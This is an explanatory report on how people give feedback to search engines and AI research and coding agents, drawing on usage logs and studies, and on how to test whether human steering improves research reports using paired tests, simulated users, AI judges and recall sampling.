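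Excite logged each click on the link as a query without words. The log held 2,543 of these, or 5% of all queries, but some came from people who had pressed the search button before typing anything. Removing the obvious mistakes left 1,597, about 3% of all queries, which came from 804 sessions, about 4% of all sessions.

Spink, Wolfram and colleagues (2001), in *Searching the Web*, analysed a larger log from that September, with 1,025,910 queries from 211,063 people. At most 9.7% of the queries were feedback. That figure counts every query without words as feedback, so if the share of mistakes was the same as in March, the real rate was about 6%.

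Even 3% may overstate how often people used feedback. In a sample of 191 longer sessions from March, people asked for the next page of results after 43% of new queries, but after fewer than 1% of feedback clicks. About half of the feedback clicks led straight to another feedback click. Excite may have logged a request for the next page of similar sites as another query without words. If so, somebody who read three pages of them would count as using feedback three times.

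Jansen, Spink and Saracevic (1999), in *The Use of Relevance Feedback on the Web*, suspected that use was low because the feature didn't work well enough. They counted a session as successful if the person used feedback and then stopped searching, which happened 63% of the time. This definition is generous, since people who give up in annoyance also stop, but the researchers still judged the success rate "just too low". The 2001 study adds that people may have found few relevant sites to start from, not wanted to search further, not known what the link did, or already been satisfied, though the search logs don't show which of these reasons applied.

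Effort is an unlikely explanation, because the link took one click. Spink, Jansen and Ozmultu also suggest that feedback users were more persistent, because their sessions were longer. Part of this difference is automatic, since a session with feedback contains at least two queries, the typed one and the click. But 55% of feedback users sent a third query, compared with 42% of all users who had sent at least two, so some of the difference may reflect persistence.

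### Feedback on AI research tools

OpenAI, Google and other developers of deep research products do not appear to have published how often people edit a plan, answer a clarifying question or interrupt a run. The nearest public data come from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) describes 258,935 queries to Asta's two tools between February and August 2025. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers, usually in about half a minute, and ScholarQA writes a report with citations in about two minutes.

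People gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of reports, but some did want to steer. One wrote in the feedback box, "Its very good but I need to add a historical component", although ScholarQA had no way to act on a follow-up. Almost 19% of ScholarQA's users submitted a near-duplicate of an earlier query, typically within 16 minutes, and most of these near-duplicates made a small change, such as specifying a format or language.

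People also put far more effort into the request than into feedback. ScholarQA queries averaged 37 words, compared with five on the institute's ordinary search engine, though long pasted passages raise that average. People were more likely to click on a cited paper when their query included a lot of context, such as a paragraph from a draft. So people who won't rate a report may still be willing to explain what they need, if the tool lets them do it at the start.

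### Why experienced programmers approve less and interrupt more

Much better figures exist for programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

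Both can rise because approving actions and interrupting the agent are alternative ways to supervise it. A beginner who checks every action in advance has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent make 20 changes unchecked has to step in when the fifth goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a move from approving actions to monitoring them.

Experience may not be the whole cause. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The auto-approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

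When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons people interrupted an agent, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of interruptions, people stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% they changed what they wanted. Telling a research agent that the worry is about nurses would belong with the 32%, so this kind of steering is common when people can see the work. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

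However, the 9% interruption rate can't be carried over to research, because the study doesn't show whether interruptions depend more on elapsed time or on the number of requests. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. If people interrupt at a steady rate per minute, interrupting 9% of 45-second turns would correspond to interrupting over 90% of 20-minute research runs, but if they interrupt at a steady rate per request, the figure would still be 9%.

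Code is also easier to check. Anthropic points out that people can run it to see whether it works, whereas checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A programmer can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but a manager who opens an accurate, well-cited page about productivity has no similar test to show whether it is the right page. Programmers are also often at the keyboard already, while Google and Kimi both tell people that they can leave during a research run.

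### Nine interventions in ten weeks

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent work for about ten weeks on improving the design of a neural network that recognises images, and listed what people did to redirect it. The agent proposed about a hundred changes, one at a time. After each proposal it trained the network, kept the change if accuracy rose and otherwise undid it.

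| When | What people changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Set the question, limits, budget and working method | The first accepted change produced about 80% of the total gain on the first set of images |
| Early on | Told the agent to stop work after submitting a job, instead of repeatedly checking the queue | The agent waited for a signal that the job had finished |
| After 42 proposals | Gave it access to research papers, required it to cite them or admit to guessing, and allowed changes to the code | The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76% |
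| Next phase | Allowed a larger network, set a harder task and told it to retune its settings | The agent reversed several earlier choices |
| During that phase | Pointed out that progress had stalled and asked for structural changes | The study doesn't measure this separately |
| Same phase | Made it read its whole log each session and keep a summary | Its later proposals became more coherent, in the researchers' judgement |
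| Before the last phase | Required bold ideas and a check for novelty, and listed five example directions | The agent tried versions of all five |
| Last phase | Switched to a much larger set of images | Two of 18 proposals improved the network |
| End | Stopped the work | – |

Some of these interventions strongly affected what the agent looked for, though none specified a particular experiment. An earlier brief had listed some of the five directions, but the agent ignored them and kept making small changes to whatever had last worked. It took them up only when people asked again and required something bold. The agent also wrote in its notes that it should move to a different kind of design, then proposed another variation on the same one. A person could have spotted this in the log without understanding much of the mathematics.

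The evidence for cause and effect is weak. There was only one run, and access to papers came at the same time as new instructions and permission to change code, so any of the three could have caused the jump to 76%.

People also did more work than the nine interventions. An appendix describes further repairs, including a script that kept the agent from training on the wrong computer, and says that people spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during active phases. If those phases covered every weekday, the watching took between 50 and 100 hours in total.

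A second log, from *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for interpreting AI models, shows a similar pattern. It records 22 human inputs to a research agent over 25.5 hours. Most of these inputs were about process, such as code to make experiments run faster. The most consequential one came less than four hours in, when somebody told the agent, which was stuck on small adjustments, to try radical approaches. The agent then came up with the successful approach on its own.

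In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours and produced a draft without any human research advice. The agents had chosen their own questions, so they couldn't stray from a question someone else had set.

### Satisfied, or unable to see the problem

Low use of feedback can mean that people are happy with what they get or that they can't see what to correct, and the logs are consistent with both. *Introducing ORKG ASK* (2025) reports the same difficulty with a search tool for research papers. Few people used its option to extract extra information from articles, and the tool's creators could not tell whether the rest were satisfied or hadn't understood the feature.

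Excite's users could see the ten results and what was wrong with them, but they still rarely clicked the feedback link, so hidden mistakes can't explain its low use. Similarly, a better view of an agent's work probably won't get most people to actively supervise it.

With research agents, though, poor visibility is an obstacle, as it was for the frequent users whom Pan and colleagues watched. The 12 researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) used coding agents for research almost daily, yet had trouble working out how the output served their goals. Their written plans hadn't specified all the choices the agents made, so the researchers had to reconstruct those choices after the run. One researcher kept a file of objectives and told the agent to consult it at every review.

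Asking people whether they are satisfied won't distinguish between the two explanations. The manager might be pleased with the report on office productivity until somebody points out that it leaves out nurses. A simple test would be to let people finish a run without intervening, then show them the sub-questions and queries and ask what they would have changed. If they would have changed nothing, they were probably satisfied. If many object as soon as they see the list, they lacked the information to correct the agent.

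A developer could also run an experiment that shows a random half of users how many queries went to each sub-question and shows the other half the usual progress display. If people rarely correct the agent because they can't see what it has neglected, the first group should make more corrections, and those corrections should concern the neglected parts of the question. If people are simply satisfied, the two groups should behave much alike. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrections from 5% to 10% of runs, at the usual significance level, would require about 435 runs in each group. A popular product could collect that many quickly.

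A third group would see the mistake but decide that fixing it wasn't worth the trouble. They wouldn't correct the agent during the experiment but would object when shown the list afterwards. Better displays would do little for them, but quicker controls might help.

### Clicks and reading time

When people don't give feedback, a system can try to infer it from their behavior. Search researchers call this implicit feedback, and the usual signals are clicks and reading time. Jansen and colleagues suggested that Excite could do something like this by looking for sites similar to any result a person opened.

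Clicks are more common than ratings. People clicked through to a paper on at least 15% of PaperFinder's reports, and Haddad and colleagues found that clicking predicted a return visit at least as well as a thumbs up did. But a click is only weak evidence that a report is good. In ScholarQA, 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated high quality received a click, compared with 3.8% of those it rated low. If half of all reports are good, a click raises the chance that a given report is good from 50% to 59%, and no click lowers it to 49.6%.

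Clicks also depend partly on a section's position. ScholarQA's users opened the second section of a report most often, and later sections less and less. Hospitals came last in the manager's report, so an agent that learned from which sections the manager opened might conclude that the manager cared about offices.

A common correction divides the click rate by the chance that people looked at the item at all:

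estimated appeal = share of people who clicked / share of people who looked

Suppose 8% of people click the top result and 80% look at it, while 4% click the fifth and 20% look at it. Dividing clicks by looks gives an estimated appeal of 10% for the top result and 20% for the fifth, so the fifth is better, despite getting fewer clicks. However, this method needs data from many people, and the manager may click only five times in a whole run.

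People's clicking habits also change as they use a tool. Between their first and fourth queries, PaperFinder's users clicked through to papers 24% less often, apparently because they could already learn enough from the list. Over the same period, ScholarQA's users became 27% more likely to click on the evidence behind a claim. An agent that treated clicks as approval would misinterpret both changes.

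Reading time is also hard to interpret. A page may stay open for ten minutes because it is useful, because it is badly written or because the reader was interrupted. The manager might spend longest on an office trial while trying to work out why it was included. If the agent took this as interest, it would search for more office trials and reinforce its mistake, as in pseudo-relevance feedback. Implicit signals are safer for deciding which of two reasonable directions to explore first than for dropping a direction altogether. Most of them also arrive when the person reads the report, too late to help the run that produced it.

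### Defaults that need one tap

A default works even for people who do nothing. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and about 80% of new users' sessions ran without full auto-approval.

Google's plan screen has a default of this kind. Because accepting the plan takes one tap while correcting it takes thought, many people will presumably accept plans they haven't read. A tap on "Start research" is therefore weak evidence that the plan is right.

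The agent could use buttons to make correcting its main assumption as easy as accepting it. It might show the manager the question "Which staff?", with "all hospital staff" already selected and "ward nurses" and "clerical staff" beside it. If the manager ignores the buttons, the run starts with the broadest reading. Tapping "ward nurses" gives the agent the most important missing fact in about five seconds.

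Two or three such choices are probably enough, since many more would feel like filling in a form. Balepur and colleagues found that people's past choices predict their new ones better than their stated rules do, so the agent can use past choices to help decide what to preselect. The final report should also name any default the person left unchanged, so the manager can see that "all hospital staff" was the agent's assumption.

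### Ten minutes for one run

Suppose the manager is willing to spend ten minutes on a run that lasts 20 and sends 80 queries. Looking at the results of every query would take longer than that, so the manager has to choose which checks are worth making. The time a check saves is, on average:

chance of a mistake × chance of noticing it × time saved by fixing it

In an example with invented numbers, the agent misreads the question in 30% of its plans, and a misread run wastes 25 minutes of the manager's time. The manager catches half of these mistakes by reading the plan, and 60% of the rest by looking at the queries later. Catching a mistake later saves less time. The comparison between the two checks doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

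| Check, one minute each | Chance of a mistake | Chance of noticing | Minutes saved if fixed | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the plan | 30% | 50% | 24 | 3.6 minutes |
| Look after query 10 | 15% | 60% | 23 | 2.1 minutes |
| Look after query 40 | 6% | 60% | 10 | 0.4 minutes |

If the agent makes all its mistakes in the plan, the first two checks save more time than they take, but the third doesn't. If another 10% of runs drift away between queries 10 and 40, the third check saves about one minute, which is roughly as long as it takes. The manager can therefore skip it unless the early queries looked doubtful.

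The ten minutes might go like this:

| When | What the manager does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Writes the request, including which staff matter and what decision the report is for | 2 |
| Before the run | Answers a question or two and reads the plan | 2 |
| After query 10 | Looks over the queries and the titles of the opened pages | 1 |
| Only if needed | Writes one correction | 2 |
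| At the end | Reads the opening, looks for an answer to each part of the question and opens the sources behind the main claim | 3 |

The agent reaches query 10 about two and a half minutes into the run, so the manager can stay for the start and then leave. If no correction is needed, the manager would do best to spend the two spare minutes on the sources. A designer can build a similar limit into the agent. SteER's tolerance setting, for example, makes each further pause harder to justify.

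People don't set aside enough time for feedback to read the report carefully. Two of the researchers interviewed for *Atlas* said they needed between 30 minutes and two hours to make sense of a run, though their runs lasted one to eight hours.

Most people may not give even ten minutes. The median ScholarQA session lasted eight minutes, including about two minutes of waiting for each report. The book *Search User Interfaces* cites a 2002 log of the AltaVista search engine in which 72% of sessions lasted under five minutes. With five minutes, the manager could spend one on the request, one on the plan, one after query 10 and two on the finished report. With only one minute, the manager should spend all of it on the request.

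## Testing whether steering kept the research on the question

The hospital manager can see that a steered report covers nurses, but can't tell whether the agent would have covered them without steering. To find out whether steering is worth the time, a team has to run the same questions with and without it.

### A paired test

Suppose a hospital group wants to test steering on 40 questions. It could proceed like this:

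1. Collect the questions from people who need the answers. Each person types a request as they normally would.
2. Before any run, each person lists what the answer must cover, and nobody shows the list to the agent. The manager's list might include whether resignations fall, among which staff, and how the wards cover nights.
3. Start two runs from each request. Leave one alone and let the person steer the other.
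4. Record every minute the person spends on the steered run, including reading and deciding to do nothing.
5. Remove phrases such as "as you asked" from both reports and put them in random order.
6. Have somebody else who knows the subject compare both reports with the list and pick the one that covers it better, or call a tie.

The list has to be written first because someone who has just read six good pages on productivity may decide that it was reasonable to ask about productivity. Lawyers face a similar temptation when they judge their own document searches. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) advises them to write a plan before the review, which can be one page for a simple case. The plan covers what they will measure, how much uncertainty they will accept, who will check the sample and what result would require more work.

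People learn things during a run that change what they want. They can add points to the list afterwards, but the grader should score the added points separately. The person who steered can't be the grader, because they will recognise their own corrections in the report.

The team should also count every question, even those where the person never stepped in. Many people don't steer, so dropping those questions would measure only how well steering works for the people who do.

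### Counting better and worse reports

Suppose the steered report is better on 26 questions, worse on 10 and tied on 4. A sign test ignores the ties and treats each of the other 36 questions as a coin toss, which is what they would amount to if steering made no difference. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (number of ways to get 10 or fewer heads in 36 tosses) / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.011

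or about 1.1%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. A split of 25 to 11 would still have fallen below the usual 5% threshold, but 24 to 12 would not.

The steered report won 72% of the untied comparisons, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 86%. This is good evidence that steering helps more often than it hurts, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how often.

A sign test also ignores the size of each difference, so it would favor steering even if steering added one minor point to 26 reports and removed the main finding from 10. The team should also report the average change in the share of listed points covered, and read the ten worse reports. Some of them may be worse by chance. Running a few requests twice without steering would show how much two reports on the same request normally differ.

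The analysis should treat each task, rather than each run, as the unit. In the IDRBench test of clarifying questions, 521 reports improved and 139 got worse, but these came from seven models doing the same 100 tasks. One unusually easy task could have produced seven improvements, so a sign test that treated all 660 reports as independent would overstate the certainty of the result. Feng and colleagues accounted for this by resampling tasks when they calculated their confidence interval.

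If the recorded time averaged six minutes for each of the 40 questions, people spent four hours steering in total. Steering produced 16 more wins than losses, so each net improvement took 15 minutes. That is little time to spend on a decision about nurses' contracts, but a lot for a question asked out of curiosity.

### Separating steering from extra work and extra facts

Steering changes more than a run's direction. Each intervention may prompt the agent to plan and search again, so a steered run does more work than an unsteered one. The person also supplies facts that the unsteered run never had.

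In IDRBench, the average report with Claude-Sonnet-4.5 cost $0.99 without questions and $2.22 with them, so extra research may account for part of its gain of about 5 points. Extra research can't explain every model's gain, because Qwen3-235B gained 5.7 points while its cost fell slightly. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't isolate the causal effect of feedback.

Control runs can separate the explanations. The coverage figures here are invented:

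| Run | What the agent gets | Listed points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | The typed request | 52% |
| Extra work | The typed request, the steered run's budget, and "check your work and continue" wherever the person stepped in | 56% |
| Facts at the start | The same budget, with everything the person later said added to the request | 67% |
| Steered | The typed request, then the person's feedback during the run | 70% |

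Steering appears to have added 18 points. Extra work accounted for 4 of them, and having the facts accounted for 11, regardless of when the agent received them. Only 3 came from receiving the facts during the run. With results like these, the team should probably focus on helping people write better requests rather than on improving the pause button.

Earlier experiments suggest that the information an agent is given often matters most. When Sabharwal and colleagues had agents review their own reports without advice, the scores barely changed. Luo and colleagues got almost the same score from a detailed request as from a shortened one followed by nine turns of questions.

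However, the manager couldn't really have given the agent all the facts at the start, because they may have learned that "four-day week" has two meanings only by watching the run. A fairer practical comparison gives people the same six minutes to improve the request before the run and then makes them leave. The same person can't use both methods on the same question, because they would carry over what they learned, so the team should assign questions to the two methods at random.

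### What simulated users make possible

A team can manage four runs for each of 40 questions, but comparing several agents and pause settings soon takes more people than it can find. The interactive runs in IDRBench used about 1,800 turns of questions. At three minutes a turn, a person would have needed about 90 hours to answer them, not counting time spent waiting. A simulated user can answer them overnight, and do so again after every change to the software.

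Results with simulated users may not carry over to people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

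The simulated users were easier to help than people. They tended to give details such as order numbers early, stayed polite and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate people also fell short of the human score, and a prompt describing how real customers behave lowered one model's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

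Changing the model that simulated the customer also shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

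Both studies used customer service, where the customer already knows the goal. In research, the person may be less sure what they want, so the gap between simulated and real users could be wider. A simulated user who answers every question fully will probably make clarifying questions look more useful than they are, and one who never gets annoyed makes ten pauses look harmless. Simulation can also understate the value of involving a person. A simulated manager with a fixed list of interests will never look at an office trial and realise that night cover is the real problem, and the chance of such a realisation is one of the best reasons to involve a person. IDRBench's check with two people is too small to show how large the gap is.

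Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The hospital group could use simulated users to choose between pause settings and keep its 40 questions for real staff. If the settings rank differently with staff, the group should use the staff results.

### What AI judges miss

A separate problem with AI judges is that a report they rate highly can still disappoint the reader. Balepur and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, starting with an AI judge and invented users, each based on one scientist's papers. MyScholarQA, their personalised agent, beat the system it was built on on all five measures of report quality. Given an invented user's papers, the judge also preferred personalised proposals to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time.

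Real people did not share this preference. In an early study, five users liked the two kinds of proposal about equally, and in DRACULA people chose the generic ones more often. The judge had correctly recognised which proposals matched the papers, but that match did not reliably predict what people wanted.

The interviews with 21 users then revealed nine common faults that the automatic measures were not designed to catch. When people disliked a proposed action, the most common reason was that it would narrow the research too much (43.8%). When they disliked how a report had carried out an action, it was often because the text was too vague (38.0%) or ignored part of what they asked for (22.8%).

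Balepur and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could find these faults when told what to look for. Four judges received a description of each fault, six examples and the material the user had seen, and had to predict whether the user was satisfied. For every output a person disliked, the test included two the same person liked. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would therefore be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the four did significantly better. The test was deliberately difficult, because one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one. A judge trained on more examples might also do better.

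Much of the research on personalisation has this problem. Of 31 papers on the subject at a major language-technology conference in 2025, only two included studies with real end users.

AI judges can also be too generous. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the length of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its scores wouldn't fix them.

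In a paired test, the AI judge can be asked only whether a report covers specific points, such as "how the wards cover nights", which is much easier to decide than whether the manager would be happy with the report. Even so, in the study of SteER's reports, the AI judge's coverage scores correlated only moderately with readers' scores. The team should have people grade a random ten of the 40 pairs and see whether they pick the same winners as the judge. If people often disagree with the judge, they should grade the rest too.

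### Estimating what the agent missed

Comparing two reports can't reveal what both runs missed. Legal reviewers call the documents they discarded the null set, and they estimate how much relevant material they missed by checking a random sample of it. The share of the null set that is relevant is called elusion.

Suppose the hospital group runs a large search. The agent finds 400 relevant documents and discards 10,000. Somebody reads 500 of the discarded ones, chosen at random, and finds that 5 are relevant:

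estimated number missed = 10,000 × 5/500 = 100

estimated recall = 400 / (400 + 100) = 80%

Five is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The true share of relevant documents among the discarded ones could plausibly be from 0.33% to 2.32%, or about 33 to 232 missed documents. The 95% interval for recall is therefore 63% (400/632) to 92% (400/433). Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that exact intervals like this one are often somewhat wider than necessary.

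Even if none of the 500 sampled documents were relevant, the agent could still have missed some. The team could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.6% of the discarded documents were relevant, which allows for up to about 60 missed documents and a recall as low as 87%.

Courts have accepted this kind of check for ordinary keyword searches. In *City of Rockford, et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc., et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois agreed that a drug company should sample its null set with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. By the standard formula, that takes about 2,400 documents. But the 2% margin applies to the share of discarded documents that are relevant, not to recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people in the legal industry often confuse the two and make recall estimates sound far more precise than they are.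 In the hospital group's case, a sample of 2,400 with 24 relevant documents would put recall between about 73% and 86%. At 30 seconds per document, getting that narrower range would take 20 hours of review instead of about four.

### Relevant documents that somebody rejected

Sampling only the unread documents assumes that the agent or person who read the others judged them correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written by an executive at a company that sells legal search services, shows how badly this can go wrong with an invented case of five million documents:

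| Group | Documents | Share really relevant | Relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

If the team samples only the unread documents, it estimates recall as 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

The error rates in this example are extreme, but a real case came close. In the review of opioid documents described earlier, a sample of the documents that the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, so the tool reported 100% recall. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, recall came to 64%. The human reviewers had rejected relevant documents, which a sample of unread documents couldn't include.

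A research agent can make the same mistake by opening a study of nurse resignations and dismissing it as off topic. The team should therefore sample the pages the agent used, the pages it opened and dropped, and the results it never opened. Gilbert (2018) set out this method in a court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. An expert receives documents from all three groups mixed together, with no sign of which group each came from. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that an estimate of recall is meaningful only if the judgements behind it are independent of the process being checked.

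Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but the parties must also consider what the review missed. The five missed documents matter little to the manager if they repeat studies the agent already had. But if one describes a hospital that tried a four-day week and lost more nurses, the report may be wrong even with 95% recall.

None of this detects pages that no query returned. If the agent never searched for "nurse retention", studies on that topic aren't in any of the three groups. By ACEDS's arithmetic for a search in stages, if the queries return 50% of the relevant documents and the agent keeps 70% of those, it has found only 35% of the relevant documents. To check the queries, the team could ask a librarian to name ten important studies without seeing the agent's results, then count how many appear anywhere in the agent's search logs.

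### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

People are poor judges of what a search has missed. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* recounts a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they were finding about 20%. The lawyers could see only the documents the searches returned, which looked good.

MyScholarQA highlighted the passages in which it had carried out each chosen action. When it highlighted nothing, some users made a similar mistake by assuming that no relevant research existed, although the system could have failed to find it.

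Satisfaction and measured correctness also often differed in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check has known faults and can reject acceptable solutions, so these people weren't necessarily wrong. But at least one of the two measures must often be wrong about whether the agent did the job, so a team shouldn't use either as a substitute for the other.

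A steered report can fit the person's wishes and still be false, for example if the manager has picked only hospitals where the four-day week worked. To check for this, the hospital group could include ten questions with well-established answers among its 40, including some answers that the person steering won't like. An independent expert would then mark each report's main conclusion right or wrong. If the unsteered agent gets eight right and the steered one six, ten questions are too few to show that steering caused the difference, but the team should look closely at the questions that only the unsteered agent got right. For questions without a known answer, somebody who hasn't seen the feedback can open the sources behind the main claims and search once for evidence against them.

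The report can also be accurate but answer a question the person would have dropped if they had known more. Suppose the manager's nurses are leaving mainly because their rosters change at short notice. An accurate report on shorter hours would please the manager but do little to keep the nurses. Checking the sources wouldn't reveal the problem, because they could all be sound.

The team could check this by researching the decision behind the question. It could run one more unsteered search on "How can a hospital keep its ward nurses?", give the manager a one-page summary of the main causes and remedies, and ask whether they would still put the original question. It should ask again a month or two later, since someone who has just spent time steering a report may be reluctant to admit that it was about the wrong thing. If people would replace their question in 8 of the 40 cases, steering kept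 a fifth of the research on questions that weren't worth asking, however well it worked.
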